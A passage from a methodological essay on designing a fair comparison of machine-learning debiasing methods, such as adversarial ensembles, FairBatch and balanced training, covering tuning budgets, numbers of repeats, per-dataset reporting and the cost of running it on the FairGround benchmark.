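An experiment to settle whether several adversaries beat FairBatch would need at least five debiasing methods: one adversary, a plain ensemble, an orthogonal ensemble, FairBatch and balanced training. The *fairlib* comparison lacked the plain ensemble, so it could not isolate the effect of the orthogonality penalty. Balanced training is needed to test whether FairBatch's adjustments improve on a data mix fixed in advance.

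Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning trials and list the settings they tried, including those that failed to train. They should tune λ separately for each number of adversaries and state whether they sum or average the losses. They should choose models on development data using a rule fixed in advance. They should also report training time and publish the full trade-off curves, which let readers with other priorities choose differently.

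The number of repeats should depend on the size of the difference researchers hope to detect. If a fairness score has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, five runs of each method give a standard error of 0.63 for the difference between two methods. Eight runs of each lower it to 0.5, just enough for a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors. The repeats should use new test splits as well as new seeds.

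Thousands of repeats on a few datasets can't show that a ranking will hold on another one. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested adjusting decisions after they are made, using 11,088 comparisons, and found that the probability of such a result by chance was below one in a quadrillion. But all the comparisons come from four datasets, so for judging whether the result holds on others, the sample size is closer to four than to 11,088. Researchers should therefore report results for each dataset separately and say on how many datasets each method wins.

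For each dataset, readers need the number of people in every combination of group and class, in both the training and test data. They also need the base rates, how accurately other features predict the protected attribute, and how the records were prepared. The report should give the exact formula for each fairness measure, and say whether it applies to scores or decisions and how it treats several attributes. At least one measure should be one the methods were not trained to improve. Where better labels exist, such as actual school results, the report should also give accuracy against those.

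Researchers who describe an adversarial method should state what input the adversary takes, whether it receives the correct label, and which layers its gradient can change. If they claim the method hides the attribute, they should also train new linear and non-linear attackers on the finished model.

This experiment would be large but feasible. Testing five methods on all 136 FairGround scenarios, with 25 settings per method and five seeds per setting, would require training 85,000 models. Using Simson and colleagues' collection of 22 dissimilar scenarios would reduce this to 13,750, and using their smallest collection, which has five scenarios, would reduce it to 3,125. Most of these models would be small and quick to train. Text and speech would need separate experiments because FairGround contains only tabular data.
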